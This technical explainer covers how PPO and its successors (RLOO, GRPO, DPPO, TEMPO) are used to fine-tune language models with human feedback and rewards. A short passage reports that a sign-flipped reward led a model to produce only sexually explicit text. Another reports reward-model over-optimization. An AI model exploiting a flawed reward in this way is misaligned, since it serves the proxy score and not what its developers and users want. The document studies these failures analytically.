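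Suppose the third token in the example had a probability of 0.20 under the reference policy and 0.33 under the rollout policy, which gives the log-ratio of 0.5. An update then raises the probability to 0.36. The probability ratio is 0.36/0.33 = 1.09, inside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. At the next iteration, the updated model becomes the rollout policy and this ratio returns to 1, but the log-ratio to the reference policy has risen to 0.59. The next time the model samples this token in the same context, the penalty will be 0.059 instead of 0.05.

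Clipping therefore doesn't limit how much the model can change over a whole run. A token that becomes 20% more probable in each iteration is about six times as probable after ten iterations, and InstructGPT's training ran for 500 iterations. The KL penalty doesn't limit the size of a single update, because the software computes it when collecting the responses and the resulting rewards stay the same while the policy changes.

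The KL penalty also determines which policy is the best possible one. Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that maximizes the penalized reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In the earlier example with two responses, A scores 5, B scores 4, and the starting model produces A with probability 0.2. If $\beta$ is 1, the best policy produces A with probability 0.40. If $\beta$ is 0.1, that probability is over 0.999. The formula doesn't include the rollout policy or the clipping range, which affect only how training approaches the optimum.

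Ziegler and colleagues used the formula for the ideal policy to check how close PPO came to it. They trained a model with 124 million parameters, using a sentiment classifier as the reward, and estimated the ideal policy's reward by sampling many texts from the reference policy and reweighting them. After two million training samples, PPO's reward was still well below the ideal policy's at the same KL divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap.

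They also found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the reference policy. So for their style tasks, they set a target KL divergence and had the software adjust $\beta$ by up to 2% at a time to reach it. The target for positive sentiment was 10 nats, or an average log-ratio of about 0.4 per token over a 24-token continuation.

Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, not from PPO. Jaques and colleagues had trained dialogue models with a form of Q-learning, which learns the values of actions instead of following a policy gradient. Optimizers other than PPO can use the same reference policy and penalty.

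### From book excerpts to chat assistants

The first of these models was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues trained it to continue book excerpts in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, using 5,000 human comparisons for each. Labellers preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. The KL penalty was part of the goal in these tasks, because labellers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

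The same group also trained a model to summarize text, using 60,000 comparisons. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers slightly preferred the source's first three sentences to the model's summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy, and considered data quality the main limit on the results.

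A programming error in the same project showed how readily PPO trains a model to produce whatever earns a high reward. The error reversed the sign of the reward, while the KL penalty still kept the model close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt.

To get better data, Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, trained their labellers, and monitored how often the labellers agreed with the researchers, which was 77% of the time. They also used larger models. Labellers preferred the summaries of their PPO-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries about 65% of the time,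 even after a correction for their greater length. These results are much stronger than those of 2019, but the data, the model size and the design of the critic had all changed, so the improvement is weak evidence about PPO itself.

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summarization to almost any kind of customer request. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example responses and trained the reward model on human rankings of four to nine responses for each of 33,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the largest of the resulting InstructGPT models to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples. They even preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT invented information in 21%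 of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Training with PPO alone also made the models worse at some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this loss by adding ordinary language-model training to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] + c\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

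where $R(x,y)$ is the reward including the KL penalty, $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's original training data, and $c$ is a weight, which they set to 27.8. They called this version PPO-ptx. For each small batch, the software computes the PPO gradient and the gradient for predicting the passages, and adds the two. It used eight passages for every sampled response. The KL penalty applies only to text that the model writes in answer to the training prompts, whereas the added term covers text of other kinds. PPO-ptx greatly reduced the losses on the tests and had little effect on labellers' preferences. The name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained this way.

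In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained dialogue models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Before RLHF, they trained the models to imitate a language model given a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, rather than fine-tuning them on human-written responses. For the final models, they retrained the reward model and the policy about once a week on new comparisons. RLHF lowered the smaller models' scores on standard tests but raised the two largest models' scores on questions asked without examples. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn against reading too much into this figure.

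Bai and colleagues used a KL weight of only 0.001. The KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually below 0.1. On their reward model's scale, a difference of 0.1 between two responses means that people are expected to prefer the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

They did, however, find signs of over-optimization. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one model to train the policy and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher ones. The experiment did not include a stronger penalty, so it cannot show whether one would have helped.

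Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They explain that when a policy changes slightly, the reward grows in proportion to the change, and the KL divergence grows in proportion to the square of the change. The pattern therefore suggests that the policy stayed close to the starting model for most of training.

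### Why researchers chose PPO

None of the four groups argued for PPO at any length, and none compared it with another reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Work | KL weight $\beta$ | Alternatives in the experiments | Stated reason for PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 0.03 and 0.1 for summaries, adjusted automatically for style | Supervised fine-tuning, copying the first three sentences | None |
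| Stiennon and colleagues | 0.05 | Supervised fine-tuning | None beyond following earlier work |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 0.02 | Supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 with a better prompt | Following Stiennon and colleagues |
| Bai and colleagues | 0.001 | Imitation of a prompted model, choosing the best of several samples | Stability |

(The KL weights are not strictly comparable, because reward models differ in the scale of their scores.)

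The best-documented explanation for the repeated use of PPO is that each group copied the one before. Ziegler and colleagues chose PPO in 2019 at OpenAI, which had invented it. Stiennon and colleagues followed them, and Ouyang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both state that they follow Stiennon and colleagues. The groups also shared members. Alec Radford co-wrote the original PPO paper and the first two language-model papers. John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, worked on InstructGPT. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on the 2019 experiments at OpenAI and on the 2022 ones at Anthropic.

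By then OpenAI had tested PPO on dozens of Atari games and made it the default algorithm for its own research. This familiarity probably led Ziegler and colleagues to choose PPO, though they do not say so.

Ziegler and colleagues used PPO2 from Baselines, OpenAI's public collection of reinforcement learning algorithms, and left most of its settings at their default values. The availability of code explains their choice of PPO better than its adoption elsewhere. At Anthropic, Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built their own training system and implemented PPO themselves. Ziegler and colleagues did publish their code, but it supported only the model with 124 million parameters. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues still complained that a lack of open-source implementations was holding back research. In 2024, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* presented a close reproduction of Stiennon and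 colleagues' summarization work on openly available models, along with the details needed to make it work.

Stability is the only technical reason that any of the four groups gave for using PPO. Bai and colleagues write that they use PPO "to stabilize RL training", but did not test whether it was more stable than an alternative. Some of their runs became unstable and ended early, especially with smaller models. Zheng and colleagues describe PPO for language models as unstable and sensitive to its settings. The 2017 control experiments had shown that a limit on policy change matters when training makes hundreds of updates per batch, far more than any of these groups made.

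Later writers have made the stability argument more specific. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, argues that PPO's main advantage over off-policy methods that learn action values is stability, which comes from its nearly on-policy data and cautious updates. This is a stronger reason to prefer PPO to Q-learning than to REINFORCE, which uses fully on-policy data.

A penalty for diverging from the reference policy keeps the model close to its starting point, and it would work equally well with REINFORCE. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) instead credits PPO's clipped objective with preventing the model from departing destructively from its pretrained knowledge. But clipping compares the policy with the rollout policy, which changes as the model is trained.

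The survey also credits InstructGPT with popularizing PPO for RLHF. InstructGPT combined PPO with example responses, human rankings, a reward model and a very large pretrained model, so its success can't be credited to PPO alone. Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning could show that training on human preferences was worthwhile, but not that this training needed PPO's critic or clipped objective.

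Researchers had other algorithms to choose from. Besides the Q-learning work on dialogue, Ziegler and colleagues cite a translation system that learned from human ratings with an off-policy method. A fair comparison at full scale would have taken a lot of compute, since a single PPO run with 6.7 billion parameters took Stiennon and colleagues about 320 GPU-days. This may explain why nobody tested PPO against other algorithms in these years, although none of the four groups gives it as a reason. Such tests came later, as researchers began to move away from PPO as the default.

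## Four views of how much of PPO a language model needs

Researchers who have compared PPO with simpler methods disagree about which of its parts a language model needs. Some would keep all of them, and some would discard nearly all. Others would keep a limit on policy change but measure the change differently. A fourth group thinks the choice depends on the task and the budget. In these debates, the usual alternative to PPO's critic is a *group baseline*, the average reward over several responses to the same prompt.

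### Group baselines: RLOO and GRPO

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) both start by sampling $k$ responses to a prompt, with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$. They give response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j, \qquad A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_k)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_k)}.$$

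RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied this method, which came from earlier work by Kool and colleagues, to RLHF. Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, because the baseline then doesn't depend on the response it helps to evaluate. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the average reward of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation.

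Suppose four answers to a maths problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. For each correct answer, the other three rewards average 1/3, so its RLOO advantage is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. For each wrong answer, the other three average 2/3, so its advantage is −2/3. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, 1/2, and divides by the standard deviation, also 1/2, so correct answers get an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. These become ±0.87 if the software divides by $k-1$ when computing the standard deviation. In both methods, every token in a response gets that response's advantage.

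Including a response in its own baseline only shrinks the advantages by a constant factor, here 3/4, which a higher learning rate can undo. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a real difference, because the divisor varies from prompt to prompt:

| Rewards | RLOO, correct | RLOO, wrong | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
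| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

For pass-or-fail rewards, *SPPO* (2026) gives GRPO's advantage in closed form. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The DeepSeek researchers sampled 64 answers per question, and a single correct answer in a group that size has an advantage of 7.9 under GRPO and 1 under RLOO. GRPO therefore puts extra weight on questions that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question under either method.

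GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective, with a separate probability ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ for each token $t$ of response $i$:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big].$$

GRPO keeps PPO's option of making several updates per batch but drops the critic and GAE. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, so that the penalty no longer complicates the advantages. The term $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference policy as $q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. This estimate is never negative. The DeepSeek researchers made only one update after each round of sampling, so clipping had almost no effect in that run.

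*DeepSeekMath* drops the critic because a critic is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. Group baselines also suit reward models, which learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the group's average removes the arbitrary zero point of the reward model's scale. However, as Lambert notes, developers often sample far more responses per prompt for GRPO than for PPO.

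Qi and colleagues use the name PPO for the clipped objective, regardless of how the advantages are estimated, so they count GRPO as a variant of PPO. If PPO also includes the critic, GRPO is a different algorithm with nearly the same loss.

### PPO with a properly trained critic

Defenders of the critic accept that PPO in its usual form fails at long reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the model's answers became much shorter and less accurate soon after training began. They blame two practices carried over from earlier work: starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, and setting GAE's parameter $\lambda$ to 0.95.

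A critic copied from the reward model makes early tokens look better than they are. The reward model was trained to score only complete responses, and it tends to give unfinished text low scores. The critic therefore predicts a low reward at the beginning and a higher one as the response grows, even if the chance of success has not changed. Suppose that chance is 0.5 throughout, but the prediction climbs from 0.1 to 0.5. Each token then seems to improve the response, and the early ones seem to improve it most because most of the climb is still ahead of them. Yuan and colleagues argue that these false advantages lead the policy to favour early tokens over later ones, which shortens its answers.

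The parameter $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 1$, a token's advantage is the reward that followed it minus the critic's prediction, so the critic serves only as a baseline. Lower values replace more of the actual reward with the critic's predictions for later tokens, which is called *bootstrapping*. At 0.95, the final reward's weight falls by 5% with each token of distance from the end. ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) calculates that only 0.6% of that weight is left after 100 tokens. If developers also train the critic with this setting, it learns almost entirely from its own earlier predictions.

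Yuan and colleagues attribute PPO's failure to faulty critic training, which developers can fix. They train the critic on responses from a fixed policy before reinforcement learning starts. They also train it towards the actual final reward, with $\lambda = 1$, even when the policy uses a lower $\lambda$.

*VAPO* argues that a critic is worth this trouble because it raises the ceiling on performance. One small mistake can ruin a long solution. A group baseline then penalizes every token equally, including the correct steps before the mistake, and it takes many samples to average out the undeserved penalties. An accurate critic would locate the mistake, because its prediction would drop there. A critic can also apply what it has learned from one problem to another, whereas a group average describes only one prompt under one version of the policy, so the policy can learn more from each rollout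 with a critic. The ByteDance researchers concede that a group average is the more stable baseline when a reliable critic is unavailable.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, argue for keeping the critic but not bootstrapping from it. They trained reasoning models using PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no KL penalty. According to their project page, StepFun's *open reasoner zero*, they preferred PPO to GRPO because a critic can detect harmful patterns such as repetition and give them low values.

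A baseline that varies within a response changes how penalties are distributed across its tokens. In a wrong answer, the reward is 0 and each token's advantage is the negative of the critic's prediction just before it. The largest penalties therefore go to tokens written while that prediction is still high. These include the token that starts a repetitive loop, but also the sound steps before it, while the rest of the loop receives only small penalties. To separate the sound steps from the token at fault within a single response, the advantage would also have to use the critic's prediction after each token. This is bootstrapping, and it introduces some bias.

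### REINFORCE with a good baseline

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO addresses problems that RLHF mostly does not have. Its designers worked with policies that started from random weights, produced very noisy gradients, and could collapse after one large update. A language model has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, but pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and the prompt concentrate most of the probability at each position on a few of them. Earlier studies had found REINFORCE too noisy for generating text, but Ahmadian and colleagues reply that those studies started from random or weak models. When the noise is already low, they argue, reducing it further with a critic does not justify the bias that the critic introduces.

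They make a similar argument about clipping. A fine-tuned language model changes slowly from one batch to the next, so its probability ratios seldom reach the clipping limits. In their runs, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time. They conclude that both clipping and the probability ratio can be removed.

Finally, Ahmadian and colleagues treat the whole response as one action, rather than each token, because only the last token receives a score and appending a token has a predictable result. This makes the task a bandit problem. Training then needs no predictions for half-written responses, only an estimate of the average reward for the prompt, which the other samples in the group supply. They describe RLOO's baseline as similar to a value function without parameters. Training recomputes it for every batch, so it cannot lag behind the policy as a critic can.

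This last argument establishes less than the other two. The whole-response and token-level formulations have the same expected gradient and differ only in how noisy their estimates of it are. A wrong step still lowers the chance of success, and a good critic could detect the drop. Whether to ignore that information therefore depends on how noisy the gradients are without it. Ahmadian and colleagues tested summaries and chat responses, and their supervised and reward models used a context of 512 tokens, which is far shorter than a long chain of reasoning.

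Yuan and colleagues agree that a single final score varies less than the rewards that accumulate over a control task, so they question whether training the critic requires any variance reduction. They still favour a $\lambda$ below 1 for the policy, because lower variance should make training converge faster.

### A trust region without the probability ratio

Qi and colleagues want to keep the trust region and replace PPO's way of enforcing it. Repeated updates and the numerical mismatch between generation and training software make the policy in training differ from the rollout policy, and the difference matters more in long text. For responses of up to $T$ tokens, Qi and colleagues prove that

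$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}) \;\ge\; L'(\pi) - 2R_{\max}\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2.$$

Here $L'(\pi)$ is the improvement that a surrogate objective predicts, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation in any state. The penalty grows roughly with the square of $T \times D_{\max}$, so for the same guarantee, the policy can change only about a tenth as much per token when responses are ten times as long. Like TRPO's bound, this one covers the worst case, so it supports limiting the change in policy but gives little help in choosing a practical limit.

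PPO's clipping is a poor substitute for such a limit, in their view, because it examines only the token that the model happened to sample. The total variation in a given state equals half the average of $|\rho - 1|$ over all possible tokens, where $\rho$ is the probability ratio and the rollout policy supplies the weights. PPO in effect estimates this average from one token. Qi and colleagues allow that one token may be enough when there are few possible actions, but a language model's vocabulary contains a great many tokens with tiny probabilities. Their example compares a rare token with a common one:

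| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Within 0.8 to 1.2? | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | No | 0.0099 |
| Common | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | Yes | 0.19 |

Clipping stops a further increase for the rare token, though its probability has hardly changed in absolute terms. It allows a further decrease for the common token, whose probability has changed 19 times as much. Qi and colleagues expect this to make it harder for rare tokens to become more likely, including ones that could start a new line of reasoning, and to allow changes large enough to destabilize the model. Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), blocks updates based on an estimate of the total variation or KL divergence.

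DPPO does not depend on a critic. Qi and colleagues think critics take a lot of compute and are often noisy, and they describe the group average as the typical way to compute advantages. They share Ahmadian and colleagues' doubts about the critic, but not their confidence that a language model can be trained without limiting policy change.

### A choice that depends on the task

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that neither PPO nor GRPO is better in general. They point out that earlier comparisons typically used one batch size and a narrow range of tasks, even though a critic's bias matters more with larger batches, which reduce only the variance.

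Their analysis, carried out at Scale AI, looks at the direction of the gradient, because common optimizers such as AdamW make updates largely insensitive to its length. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between an estimator's average gradient and the true one, so that $c = 1$ means the same direction. Let $\nu$, the *noise scale*, be the variance of the estimate from one response divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

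$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Suppose a group baseline has $c = 1$ and a noise scale of 1,000, while a critic cuts the noise scale to 100 but introduces errors that lower $c$ to 0.8:

| Batch size | Cosine with critic | Cosine with group baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The critic gives the better direction for batches of fewer than 1,500 responses, and the group baseline does for larger ones. Relying less on bootstrapping raises $c$ but usually also raises the noise, which can move the crossover to a larger batch. Longer tasks can also move the crossover to a larger batch. Wei and colleagues show that when the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the true gradient does not shrink, an upper bound on the noise scale grows in proportion to the number of actions. If a longer task made both noise scales in the example ten times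 larger, the crossover would be at 15,000 responses.

When an agent works through dozens of steps in a software environment, each rollout takes a lot of compute, so training a critic can take less compute than collecting a much larger batch. For short answers, the extra samples may take less compute than the critic. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the batch size and the degree of bootstrapping together. Their training runs broadly follow this pattern, although they measured gradient directions only in control tasks, where it is practical to estimate the true gradient well.

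### Where the views part

The four positions conflict on these points:

1. How much the pretrained start changes. Ahmadian and colleagues infer from it that gradients have little noise, whereas Wei and colleagues expect noise to increase with the length of the task. The start also helps the policy more than the critic. As *GRPO-λ* (2025) points out, the policy is far better than random when reinforcement learning begins, but the critic often starts as a reward model, which nobody trained to predict the policy's future reward. Yuan and colleagues regard this as a fault that pretraining the critic can fix.

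2. How far the policy drifts between samplings. Ahmadian and colleagues find the drift negligible, and Qi and colleagues think it can destabilize training. Both could be right about their own set-ups, because the drift depends on the number of updates per batch and on how closely the generation and training software agree. Hu and colleagues made twelve critic updates per batch but only one policy update, which left clipping little to do.

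3. Whether the probability ratio tracks that drift. The *VAPO* researchers keep the ratio but raise its upper limit to give rare tokens more room, a change that Qi and colleagues consider a treatment of the symptom. Wei and colleagues ignore tokens whose ratio falls outside a range of 0.5 to 5, and use this rule for PPO and GRPO alike, so their comparison cannot settle the matter. If the drift is as small as Ahmadian and colleagues believe, the choice of measure hardly matters.

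4. Whether a critic's errors cost more than its variance reduction saves. Ahmadian and colleagues think they do in RLHF, Yuan and colleagues think better training can make the errors small enough, and Wei and colleagues make the answer depend on the batch size. The objection about bias applies only to bootstrapping, not to a critic that serves purely as a baseline. *SPPO* raises a further possibility, that PPO's instability comes from dividing the task into tokens and not from any basic difficulty in estimating values. A critic that predicts only the average reward for each prompt might then be enough.

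## What a pretrained starting policy changes

Text generation differs from simulated control in several ways, and each difference affects the case for a particular part of PPO.

| Feature | Simulated control | Text generation | What the control version motivated in PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random weights | Pretrained and usually fine-tuned | The clipped objective, to prevent collapse after one large update |
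| Actions | A few continuous quantities, such as joint torques | One token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more | The sampled action's ratio as a measure of policy change, and the optional bonus for varied actions |
| Next state | Can depend on chance | The old text plus the new token | The critic, which averages over what might follow |
| Reward | At most time steps | Usually once, at the end | GAE with $\lambda$ below 1, which gives most weight to what happens soon after an action |
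| Return | Discounted | Undiscounted | The discount factor in GAE and in TRPO's bound |

Pretraining makes it possible for the policy to learn from a single reward at the end of the output. A robot that moves at random will sometimes move forward and earn a reward, but random tokens almost never form a correct translation. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) point out that all the methods they tested would fail from a random start, because no sampled translation would earn a reward.

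A discount factor below 1 penalizes long responses when the only reward comes at the end. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 for a correct answer would be discounted to 0.37 at the first token of a 100-token response, and to 0.00004 at the first token of a 1,000-token response. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025) explains that developers usually set $\gamma$ to 1 to avoid this penalty.

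### How concentrated next-token probabilities are

Ahmadian and colleagues base their claim that RLHF gradients have little noise partly on measurements of a Llama chat model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model was much less certain about the first token of a response than about later ones. At each step after the first, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 together had over 90%.

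Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that a model's certainty about the next token varies widely between positions. They had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, write over a million tokens on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. For each position they computed the *entropy*, the average of $-\log p$ over the possible next tokens, which is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 for a fair coin toss. Just over half the positions had an entropy below 0.01, so one token had more than 99.8% of the probability. A fifth had an entropy above 0.672, about that of a 60–40 choice between two tokens.

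The tokens predicted with the most certainty mostly complete words, formulas or code. The least certain are often words such as "however", "suppose" or "since", where the reasoning can take a new direction. Wang and colleagues call these *forking tokens*.

The two sets of measurements are compatible, because an average of 60% on the top token can come from a mix of positions with one plausible token and positions with several. Moderate uncertainty also compounds over a response. If the top token had a 60% probability at every step of a 60-token reply, the model would produce the reply made entirely of top tokens about five times in 100 trillion samples.

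Gradient noise is lower at positions where the policy gives one token nearly all the probability. A network computes a score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities $p_j$. The squared length of the log-probability gradient with respect to those scores is on average $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$. This is 0.48 when two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, but only 0.004 when one token has 99.8%. Most of the noise and most of the opportunity to learn therefore come from positions where more than one token is plausible. Ahmadian and colleagues' argument works best for short replies, because a long chain of reasoning has far more of these positions.

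To test how much learning depends on the forks, Wang and colleagues trained models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and a higher upper clipping limit. In one version, they used only gradients from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy.

| Starting model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 34.6% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
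| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% | 50.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% | 63.5% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Training on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy gave much worse results, but discarding them helped only the larger models. Tran and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on only the high-entropy tokens, and compared this method with GRPO on six sets of problems. It scored lower than GRPO in 11 of the 12 comparisons, mostly by less than two points. The evidence that low-entropy tokens contribute little is therefore stronger than the evidence that ignoring them helps.

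Control policies usually have no such pattern. Wang and colleagues note that they typically draw each action from a bell curve of preset width, so their entropy is the same at every step. A bonus for varied actions can then encourage exploration evenly. In text, the same bonus also adds randomness where a word or formula has only one sensible continuation. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of randomness by changing the sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities. Raising it at the forks gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, where the added randomness could make the model produce nonsense.

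### One action or many

Ahmadian and colleagues treat a response as one action because each next state is predictable and only the finished response receives a score. They add that the first token narrows the model's options more than any later token. As separate evidence, they report training runs in which REINFORCE did better than PPO.

But a predictable next state does not make the outcome predictable, because the model still has to choose the remaining tokens. A partial response that contains a sound plan has a better chance of success than one that contains an error. Tran and colleagues estimate that chance without a critic. Because the state is only text, responses that begin with the same tokens have passed through the same states. The average reward of all sampled responses that share a beginning is therefore an estimate of its value, $V$. Their method, TEMPO, adds the change in value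 at each token to GRPO's advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

Suppose a model writes four answers to an algebra problem. Two begin with "Factor" and two with "Expand". Only one answer is correct, and it begins with "Factor". The average reward is 0.25 at the prompt, 0.5 after "Factor" and 0 after "Expand".

| Answer | GRPO, every token | TEMPO, first token | TEMPO, where the answer parts from the other with the same start |
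|---|---|---|---|
| "Factor", correct | 1.73 | 2.31 | 2.89 |
| "Factor", wrong | −0.58 | 0 | −1.73 |
| "Expand", wrong (both) | −0.58 | −1.15 | −0.58 |

In the wrong answers, GRPO penalizes "Factor" as heavily as "Expand", while TEMPO doesn't penalize "Factor" at all. However, TEMPO's value estimates become crude once an answer diverges from all the others, because the estimate is then just that answer's own reward. The token where the answers diverge gets the extra penalty, even if the actual mistake comes hundreds of tokens later.

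On the MATH set of competition problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 87.0% after training with TEMPO, 82.4% with GRPO and 81.6% with PPO. The scores for the 4-billion-parameter model were 91.0%, 87.6% and 87.4%. These results suggest that differences between partial responses contain useful information, though PPO, with its learned critic, did not score higher than GRPO on this test.

Some of the effect of training comes from the first token of the response. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with the same model after GRPO on 120 AIME problems. The share of correct samples rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model usually opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, about 35% of the full gain.

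Later tokens raised accuracy more than the opening did. Zhang and colleagues let the base model write each response but inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. They did this at about 4% of positions, and accuracy reached 18.4%. The opening "Alright" added 3.2 points, and the replacements after it added 5.2. This supports the view that individual decisions within a response matter, but it does not show that the optimizer has to credit them separately, because the trained model was produced by GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage.

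### Whether training only sharpens the model

Sampling from a pretrained model also limits what training can discover. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) warned that training might improve translation mainly by raising the probability of tokens that were already likely.

They attribute this to the model mostly sampling responses that are already probable, since a positive reward makes any sampled response more probable. In the earlier two-response example, equal positive rewards without a baseline would give an average gradient of zero, because A is drawn less often but each draw of A produces a larger gradient. Even so, four draws in five would make B more probable.

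Choshen and colleagues simulated a single next-token choice, starting from a real translation model's probabilities over about 30,700 tokens. The reward was 2 for the best token, 1 for the other tokens that initially ranked highest, and 0 for the rest. REINFORCE made the best token the top choice within 100,000 steps only if that token had started in second place. If the token had started below fourth place, its probability had hardly risen after a million steps. In the real translation model, when the correct token was not the top choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

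They also trained that model with a reward based on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. Its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they gave every translation the same reward, the score rose to 30.72, which suggests that basing the reward on BLEU made almost no difference.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the comparison under more conditions. They used two kinds of text for the further training: the kind the models had already been trained on and a new kind.

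| Training | BLEU, familiar text | BLEU, unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, with five samples per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |

On familiar text, even the best method gained only about half a point, so informative rewards had little room to outperform a constant one. On unfamiliar text, informative rewards clearly mattered. The constant reward increased the probability of the model's top tokens the most but did not improve translation, so greater confidence cannot explain the gains. A baseline helped because it let training make poor samples less probable. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that more exploratory sampling moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks.

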